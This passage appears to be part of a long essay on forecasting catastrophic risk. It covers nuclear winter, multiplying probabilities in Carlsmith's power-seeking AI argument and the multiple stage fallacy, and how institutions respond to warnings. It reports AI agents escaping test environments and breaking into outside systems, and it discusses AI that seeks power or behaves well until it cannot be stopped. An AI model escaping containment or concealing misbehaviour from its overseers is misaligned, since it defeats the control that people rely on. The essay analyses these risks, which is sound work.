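Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their largest scenario, a war between the United States and Russia kills about 360 million people directly. That is less than 5% of today's population, so the direct deaths alone would not be a global catastrophe under the 10% definition. If countries stopped trading food, more than five billion others would have none by the end of the second year. In their smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan kills 27 million people directly and leaves about 255 million without food.

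These estimates depend on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a lasting winter. Robock and others replied that the simulated target contained too little fuel. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and modern cities contain different materials from the wooden cities that burned in the Second World War.

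Nuclear winter would make extinction much easier to imagine, but probably wouldn't be enough to cause it. Even in the largest scenario of Xia and colleagues, more than a billion people still have food, and countries such as Australia might be able to feed themselves. For everyone to die, survivors everywhere would also have to fail to farm, fish or keep order for years. Someone who doubts that the soot would reach the stratosphere should considerably lower the probability they give to a billion deaths, and lower the probability of extinction even more, but has no reason to change the probability of nuclear war.

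## Whether disaster or safety needs many things to happen together

Extinction by nuclear winter would take several further failures after the war itself. Some people think an AI catastrophe would also need a long run of failures, while others think survival needs a long run of successes. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds on each of six independent questions about AI. If disaster requires all six to turn out badly, its probability is (½)⁶, or about 1.6%. If safety requires all six to turn out well, the same even odds make the probability of disaster about 98.4%.

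### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the route to catastrophe into six premises. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He estimated how likely it is that such systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

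| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
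| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities are all at least 40%, but their product is only about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and he calls the numbers unstable. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15%, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, would double the product. A reader who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first two premises nearly certain would get about 10% from the other four.

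Carlsmith saw several ways in which the method could mislead him. When judging a later premise, it is hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier ones are true. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. And the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false. He therefore wrote another version with only three premises, which also gave about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also pointed out that a shorter argument can hide conditions that a disaster requires.

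### Soares's numbers for the same argument

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares assigned his own probabilities to the three-premise version. He gave 85% to developers being able to build such systems by 2070, 95% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 95% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe once deployed, for a product of 77%.

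Soares suspected that the longer version would give him a lower total, so he tried it. His quick guesses for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His opinion of AI had not changed, and he thought both totals were too low.

Soares argued that the effect is much stronger for people who try to sound reasonably uncertain. They will give each step about 50%, so an argument with n steps will produce a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

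The format can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%, though. Doubling the number of steps lowered Soares's estimate by only eight percentage points. If we assume the first premise, that developers can build such systems, Carlsmith's numbers imply that catastrophe is about 8% likely, while Soares's imply about 90%. They disagree about AI itself, including how hard alignment is and how competently people would respond to trouble. Carlsmith explained that he gives a significant chance of "no" to many premises on which Soares is more than 90% sure, and that these differences compound.

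Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a case that humanity will be fine. In that version, people survive if any one of the premises fails. The calculation is the same, and it gives about a 95% chance of survival. Soares said that a real test would list what has to go *right*. As an illustration, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research community that deals with it competently (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%, and the chance of disaster is 77.5%.

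Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival needs all three. If people still had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, their overall chance would be 46%, about twice as high. The same criticism applies to any list of requirements, including the much longer one Soares published in 2022.

Carlsmith thinks every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", the number of separate conditions that a good formulation should bring out. For example, being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, requires three separate unlikely events. Soares agrees that some claims require many conditions and others don't. The number of conditions is undisputed in the lottery example, but he and Carlsmith disagree about whether disaster or survival is the outcome that requires many conditions.

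### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this mistake the *multiple stage fallacy*. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but the chance on prediction markets was 75%.

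Yudkowsky breaks the fallacy into three errors:

- *Updating too little.* The probability for each stage should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. A forecaster who merely imagines Trump winning the early contests changes her mind about him much less than one who watches him do it.
- *Missing other routes.* The outcome may not need every stage on the list. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to get through Silver's last stage.
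- *Guessing near the middle.* People avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything seem unlikely.

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer when the probabilities are right, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. One surprising nomination can't show that the method is biased, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and the Arbital entry allows that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. Showing a bias would require comparing many forecasts made in stages with what happened.

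### Five ways out

Bentham's Bulldog got his 2.6% by multiplying the chances that each of five ways of avoiding catastrophe would fail, given that the ones before it had failed.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
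| People see a near miss and shut the systems down | 60% | 40% |
| The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The failures multiply to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

He knew about the multiple stage fallacy but said he had not committed it, because he had conditioned each number on the earlier failures. In Silver's case, he said, a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass them all. He saw no such link for AI. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument depends on several uncertain claims.

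Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but accuses the blogger of all three errors. On updating, he objects to the blogger's remark that he had taken "the outside view on each step". Splitting a forecast into stages is a way of taking the inside view, and Harms thinks the probabilities it needs can't come from a general feeling of uncertainty. He imagines someone who divides the next century into years and decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence sounds reasonable for each. That person gets a 63% chance of extinction without having learned anything about AI.

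The arithmetic is the same as for a 1% yearly hazard of nuclear war. It is sound if there is good evidence for the 1%, but not if the forecaster chose that number because it sounded cautious.

Updating could raise the 2.6% considerably. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so he should be less confident in better methods. If those have failed too, he has less reason to trust institutions to recognise a near miss and act on it. Lowering his 70% for better methods to 50%, and his 60% for a shutdown to 40%, would raise the total to 6.5%.

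Harms also names routes to disaster that the list leaves out. Someone could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, one hostile system could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were well behaved, or people could gradually lose their power to systems that outcompete them. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate probability of 8%, because his 2.6% covers only misalignment. Together they come to roughly 10%, so quoting the 2.6% as his probability of an AI catastrophe understates it by a factor of about four.

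The charge that he guessed near the middle is harder to prove. His probabilities of 60% and 70% may reflect a reluctance to commit himself or his considered view, and a reader can't tell which from the numbers alone. A critic therefore has to show that a particular number is wrong. Harms tries to do this for ordinary training, with objections about how AI models behave rather than about the number of stages.

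### When the steps share a cause

The updating error matters most when the steps are correlated. Suppose there are three safeguards against a disaster, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%.

Now suppose that all three safeguards depend on whether institutions are competent, and that institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing if institutions are competent and a 90% chance if they are not. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is now half of 0.1³ plus half of 0.9³, or 36.5%.

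To estimate correctly, in stages, the chance that all three safeguards fail, a forecaster would have to give the first a 50% chance of failing, the second an 82% chance if the first has failed, and the third an 89% chance if both have. If she gives each one 50%, her answer will be about a third of the correct one.

Accounting for correlation can also correct estimates of disaster risk that are too high. If safety requires all three safeguards to work and they are independent, the chance of safety is 12.5% and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. With the shared cause, the chance of safety rises to 36.5% and the chance of disaster falls to 63.5%.

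| Chance of disaster | Independent safeguards | Safeguards with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster requires all three to fail | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Safety requires all three to work | 87.5% | 63.5% |

The more strongly the steps are correlated, the less it matters whether a forecaster breaks disaster or safety into steps. If the safeguards always worked or failed together, both estimates would be 50%.

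Soares conceded in 2022 that adding requirements to his list cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. For example, survival might require ten things to go right, each with a 95% chance if humanity proves competent and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the chance of competence is 10%, each requirement has a 27.5% chance on average. Treating the ten as independent gives a chance of survival of about one in 400,000, but because they all depend on competence, the correct answer is about 6%. This would still fit his view that ruin is more than 90% likely, but that view would depend mostly on a single judgement about competence and very little on the length of the list.

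Mueller's argument that nuclear terrorists would have to complete about twenty tasks has the same weakness. A group that has completed fifteen of them has shown that it is unusually capable. If one group in a hundred had a 95% chance at each task and the rest had 50%, a group picked at random would have about a 0.36% chance of completing all twenty. That is small, but thousands of times higher than the one-in-a-million chance it would have if every group had 50% at each task.

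Carlsmith doubts that the steps in his own argument are so closely linked. The technical difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond. But he accepts that a forecaster's errors may be linked even when the events are not. If she learns that Yudkowsky was right about a premise she had confidently rejected, she should take his opinion of the others more seriously. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of raising his probability for the fifth premise, because a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may also be one where it can do far worse. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would alone double his overall estimate.

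### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and list the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
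- *Oversight*: some systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The three philosophers compare these to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second, and so on. Only four tails in a row mean destruction, so its probability is the product of the four chances of tails. They work this out for several imaginary forecasters:

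| Chance that the layer works, if the earlier ones failed | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

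The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so over four layers the pessimist's probability of destruction is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high. Smaller differences also compound, especially among optimists. Someone who gives every layer an 80% chance of working instead of 90% gets a probability of destruction sixteen times as high, 0.16% instead of 0.01%. Near the pessimistic end, the same ten-point change has a much smaller proportional effect. Raising every layer's chance of working from 10% to 20% only lowers the probability of destruction from 66% to 41%.

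Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable, because each layer faces serious difficulties. Oversight is especially demanding because they consider a period of a few thousand years. To have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, oversight could have a yearly chance of failing of no more than about one in 28,000. More moderate optimists also have to make strong claims. Someone who gives even odds that one of the two plateaus will save humanity must be 90% sure that alignment or oversight will save it if neither does, to keep the total risk to 5%.

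This framing requires optimists to explain how humanity will survive, not just criticise other people's stories of disaster. That is fair, since neither outcome should be presumed true until refuted. But the optimists' numbers could still be right, and the table can't show which column is closest to the truth.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

Carlsmith's method and the survival stories both multiply a list of probabilities, but the first can underestimate the risk and the second can overestimate it. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, points out that describing a route to disaster gives a lower bound on the risk because there may be other routes, while listing ways to survive gives an upper bound because the list may be incomplete. He recommends using both methods and concluding that the risk lies between the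 two results.

The probability that all the listed conditions hold is a lower bound on the probability of disaster if those conditions are together enough to cause it. The probability that every listed safeguard fails is an upper bound if disaster can't happen unless they all fail. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the total risk from AI, because his list may leave out ways to survive and certainly leaves out some routes to disaster.

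Dung's example of an overlooked way to survive is a world where many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile, hold each other back. He suggests that no human has yet destroyed humanity partly because nobody is powerful enough to do it alone and large groups find it hard to coordinate. Adding a category for "other ways to survive" wouldn't help much, since nobody can estimate the probability of something they haven't thought of.

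In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their model gives an upper bound and are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth layer, but they doubt that the estimate is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing what might keep him away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. There could be other reasons, but it would be odd if one of them were the cause. The comparison is somewhat too reassuring, because people have long experience of why guests stay away and none of living with superintelligent machines.

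Arithmetic supports their view better than the party example does. A fifth layer with a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed would lower every result in their table by a fifth, taking the pessimist's estimate from 66% to 52%. A missed route to disaster can change a low estimate far more. One overlooked route with a probability of 5% would roughly double Carlsmith's original figure. Carlsmith doubts that the routes he left out account for anything close to half of the total risk from power-seeking AI.

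Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, challenges the upper bound in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. The bound holds only if a single working layer is enough to save humanity. She thinks ordinary AI, spread through banks, armies and governments, could gradually weaken them until some shock brought them down together, much as banks became fragile before the financial crisis. A technical plateau would not prevent this. If one plateau in ten ended in such a collapse, the moderate optimist's risk would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%, well above the supposed maximum.

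Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI could destroy humanity over several centuries, this would not count as a technical plateau by their definition. Their answer keeps the bound valid but makes a technical plateau less likely, so anyone who accepts it should put a lower number in the first row of the table.

### Bounds made of guesses

Even if the logic is right, the result is still a guess because the probabilities being multiplied are guesses. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities were ten percentage points too high, the correct product would be 1.6%, and the real risk could be well below his "lower bound" of 5%. If each were ten points too low (with the last premise limited to 100%), the correct product would be about 13%. The moderate optimist's upper bound is just as sensitive, rising from about 6% to 13% if each layer has a 40% chance of working instead of 50%.

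Dung suggests a test that might catch some of these errors. If somebody's lower bound is higher than her upper bound, at least one of her estimates must be wrong. For example, she can't accept both Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% and the moderate optimist's upper bound of 6.25%, if both refer to the same outcome. The two figures cover different periods, but they still conflict, because a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe within the next few thousand years. A difference in outcome might reconcile them, since Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment as a disaster, whereas Cappelen and colleagues count it as survival if AI rules politically but people can still run their own lives.

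Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a person's optimism or pessimism probably affects both estimates. An optimist who gave each of Carlsmith's premises 20% would get a lower bound of 0.0064%, and an upper bound of 0.01% using the strong optimist's numbers for the four layers. A pessimist who accepted Soares's 77% as a lower bound and gave each layer a 5% chance of working would get an upper bound of 81%. Both ranges are narrow and consistent, yet they differ by a factor of roughly ten thousand. To find out which is closer to the truth, the two would need evidence about particular steps, such as how often dangerous behaviour gets past testing and what people do when they discover it.

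## Whether warnings bring a response in time

Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% chance that people would see a near miss with AI and shut the systems down. Soares expects governments to handle AI about as badly as he thinks the United States handled COVID-19. Two people who agree about all the technical dangers can disagree about whether catastrophe is the default because they expect different responses to warnings.

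A forecaster can make the assumption explicit by listing the possible responses, R₁, R₂ and so on, and averaging over them:

P(catastrophe) = P(R₁) × P(catastrophe if R₁) + P(R₂) × P(catastrophe if R₂) + …

The responses must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Each "P(catastrophe if R)" is a conditional forecast, which experts can estimate even if they have no idea what governments will do. Readers can then supply their own probabilities for the responses.

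### What safeguards might be worth

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, applied this approach to epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic would pass 50% after about 230 years at 0.3%, and after about 46 years at 1.5%.

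AI had already reached that level, though most participants thought it would not do so until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports an April 2025 result in which OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists on a test the researchers ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio.

Now that the capability has arrived, the 0.3% estimate should go up, but it may not need to go all the way to 1.5%. The baseline should already have been an average over futures with and without the capability, and a one in five chance of a 1.5% risk would account for all of the 0.3%. The experts must therefore have thought the capability unlikely to arrive so soon, which is why the estimate should rise. The rise may be smaller because an expert asked to imagine a model that beats virologists on a test might picture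 one that is also very good at the rest of the work. If the test turned out to be easier than the work, passing it is less alarming than the expert assumed.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures by another method, combining past cases with expert judgement. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another tenth of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. This somewhat supports the size of the increase, though both estimates rely on experts imagining something that has never happened.

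The biosecurity study also covered safeguards, but for a different scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The first measure included keeping the leading models private, because nobody can enforce restrictions on a model that anyone can download and alter.

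Two people can agree with the experts about the biology and still reach different estimates of the risk, because they disagree about whether both safeguards will be in place. If one thinks there is an 80% chance that they will be, the yearly risk is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 1.25%, or about 0.6%. If the other puts that chance at 20%, it is about 1.1%. Assuming the safeguards are either in place for a full fifty years or absent throughout, the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time is 24% for the first person and 41% for the second.

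### The June 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the wave that closed on 10 June 2026, in which participants estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years) in each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

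| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same formula applies to the speed of progress. If the rapid and slow futures were the only possibilities and equally likely, the risk by 2100 would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%, or 6%. With a 90% chance of rapid progress, it would be 9.2%. No mixture of the two can exceed 10%, so on these figures an AI catastrophe this century is a tail scenario however fast the technology advances. The figures exclude a permanent loss of control without mass deaths.

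The 10% already accounts for the response each forecaster expected. Suppose it averages two equally likely cases, an 18% risk if governments respond badly and a 2% risk if they respond well. A reader who accepts those two estimates but gives a good response only one chance in ten should put the risk at about 16%. The panel did not ask for such a breakdown. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

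A response could also change the speed of AI progress. If new rules lowered the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 25%, the risk in the two-future example would fall from 6% to 4%. This assumes that deliberately slowing AI makes the world as safe as one where progress would have been slow anyway, which may be too optimistic. A world where progress is slow without intervention might be safer partly because powerful AI is very hard for any government to build, including a careless one.

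The panel also estimated how likely a serious *warning shot* is, meaning a smaller harm or a visible sign of danger that could prompt action. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance of one by then. In the rapid scenario, AI matches the best people by 2030. A government that waits for a disaster on this scale may well not act until after the most capable systems have arrived.

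The experts do not seem to expect governments to wait. They gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. But a single restriction on one model would count, so governments could fulfil this forecast without doing enough.

A separate survey of 272 experts compared the present course with a better response. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that on the present course, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that with "pragmatic mitigations", only five had a chance above 10%, though all 24 remained above 5%.

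The difference between 18 and five suggests that these experts think action would help a great deal. The probabilities themselves are hard to accept. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely within five years. The risks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it is still difficult to reconcile with the panel's 31% by 2035 for an event that could be much smaller. The definition of a catastrophe explains part of this. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but so did $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society, and the list of risks includes inequality and unemployment.

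### After Cuba and COVID-19

The Cuban missile crisis produced a quick response. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, so the crisis was not the only cause, but it gave both leaders a personal reason to finish the talks.

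Meanwhile, the arms race took the world from fewer than 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 to about 70,000 by 1986. Soviet leaders had learned from the Cuban missile crisis that they were weaker than the Americans, so they set out to catch up. Governments made it easier to stop a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but they also made the worst possible war much larger. Someone who worries mainly about accidents can reasonably call this a success, but it looks much worse to someone who worries about nuclear winter.

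COVID-19 also prompted an impressive emergency response but weak preparation for the next pandemic. Regulators authorised effective vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement at the World Health Assembly until May 2025. Even then, they still had to negotiate how countries would share dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, which was one of the hardest questions. By that time the United States had announced it was leaving the World Health Organization. In August 2025 its health department began cancelling 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although this technology had produced some of the first successful vaccines against COVID-19.

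South Korea is a better example of learning from a small disaster. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, South Korea was testing widely within weeks, while the United States was still struggling to produce a working test. Other governments also knew about MERS, but South Korea's had dealt with an outbreak itself, and that experience probably matters more than how much information a warning contains.

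A slow response also adds risk because the danger continues in the meantime. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.7% during an eight-month delay and nearly 5% during a five-year one. If the yearly risk is rising, as many people expect with AI, the risk from the longer delay is even higher.

### Responses to AI incidents in 2026

Governments and companies have now had several AI warnings, and the US government acted first, over possible misuse. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to ensure it complied. The order doesn't settle the panel's question about restricted releases, because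 the models were already public.

The government showed that it could act fast, but it may not have acted on the right problem. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed that somebody had shown officials a way around the model's safeguards, and that this exposed only minor software flaws that rival models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, though it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned less than three weeks later. According to DW, the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them.

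Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped developing its models in July. In August it moved resources from training to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In late September it paused training again after disclosing further incidents, and said it would resume only when it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

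These decisions required sacrifices and followed incidents that did little lasting damage, so they are good evidence that a company in a race will sometimes stop without a disaster. But they were voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse them whenever it judged its safeguards adequate. The incidents it disclosed in September had happened during the summer, so most of the people who might have responded did not learn of them for weeks or months.

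Governments responded more cautiously to these incidents. In September President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A week later he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether any of these promises should become law.

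The European Union has binding rules but has been slower to use them. Its regulators asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. By early December they were preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) had already described this dispute in October.

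Some forecasters on the panel had expected governments to be slow to restrict releases, because companies would hold back their own models and make state action seem unnecessary. Events in the autumn of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. The companies' restraint lowers the risk while it lasts, but it may delay the rules that would be needed if it ended.

### Whether small harms are enough

On an optimistic reading of this record, people correct their mistakes as the harm becomes visible. Most dangerous technologies became safer through many small accidents rather than one large one, and slow adoption would give people more time to learn from each accident. After the Cuban missile crisis, after MERS and again in 2026, somebody with the power to act intervened well before the worst outcome. A forecaster who assumes that precautions will stay as they were before each warning will predict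 too many disasters.

On the pessimistic reading, institutions react to the last incident and then lose interest, or they react in ways that leave the main danger in place. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to expect this in a race to build AGI, even if everyone understands the danger. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified example with two developers:

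1. Winning the race is worth 10 to a developer and losing it is worth nothing. Whoever wins has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of them 100.
2. A developer that wins can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. If its rival wins, it can expect −20. Winning is better by 8.
3. A warning shot persuades both that a disaster would cost 1,000. Winning is now worth −192 and losing −200. Winning is still better by 8, so neither has any more reason to let the other go first.
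4. If a developer thinks its rival is more careless, with a 30% chance of disaster, the warning makes things worse. The advantage of winning was 18 before the warning and is 108 after it.

The fourth step describes a belief that AI companies often express about their competitors. But the example only compares winning with losing. If both developers stopped, each would get zero, which was 20 better than losing before the warning and is 200 better afterwards. So a warning that does nothing to slow a race by itself may still make an agreement to stop much more attractive. According to the paper, a severe enough warning could still work by leading regulators to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm. OpenAI says it supports international rules on when development should slow or stop, as one would expect from a company that would slow down if its rivals had to as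 well.

The events of 2026 make it hard to maintain that nobody will respond to AI warnings. They are weaker evidence that the response will be good enough, and experts have not settled which measures would work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists and describes the effectiveness of the legal and policy options as uncertain. The case for optimism is strongest for dangers that cause frequent, visible and limited harm, such as laboratory accidents or clumsy AI agents. It is weakest for a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, or for a gradual loss of control in which no single event is shocking enough to serve as a warning.

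### Forecasts that defeat themselves

When a warning works, the forecast behind it can look wrong. In September 2014 America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. But the agency had also modelled what would happen if most patients were isolated and the dead were buried safely, and in that scenario the epidemic was nearly over by January. People did change their behaviour, and governments sent help. The forecast of 1.4 million assumed that neither would happen, so the low final count does not show it was wrong.

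If people act on a warning and no disaster follows, that is little evidence that the warning was wrong. Suppose we give even odds to two views of a danger. On the alarming view, disaster is 60% likely if nobody acts and 5% likely if people do. On the other view, there is no danger. If nobody acts and no disaster follows, the probability of the alarming view should fall from 50% to about 29%. If people act and no disaster follows, it should fall only to about 49%, because that outcome was likely on both views.

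*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a possible treaty restricting AI development. A few years without serious incidents under the treaty would be only weak evidence that it was safe to lift the restrictions. Voters and politicians may still conclude that the restrictions are unnecessary, so a precaution can lose support because it worked.

Reassuring forecasts can make themselves wrong too, by making people less likely to act. On the alarming view, the risk of disaster is 60% if people don't act and 5% if they do. If the chance that they act is twice the published probability of disaster, a forecast of 5% leaves only a 10% chance of action, so the true risk is about 55%. A forecast of 50% makes action certain, and the true risk drops to 5%. Only a forecast of about 29% is still right after people react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and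 Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a figure generally exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which is the part of the problem forecasters understand least.

A pessimist whose disaster fails to arrive can always credit the response to the warning. Forecasters can guard against this by publishing forecasts in advance both with and without a response, as the Ebola modellers did, and by saying what would count as a response. Places that did not respond can also serve as a comparison. Before the year 2000, many governments spent heavily to stop computers from misreading the new date, and very little went wrong. Very little went wrong in Italy and Russia either, though they had done much less. They may have benefited from software that others had repaired, but their experience is still a reason to think that some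 of the alarm was excessive. This kind of comparison would not be possible for an AI catastrophe that reached every country at once.

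## What forecasting tournaments show, and whether such forecasts deserve trust

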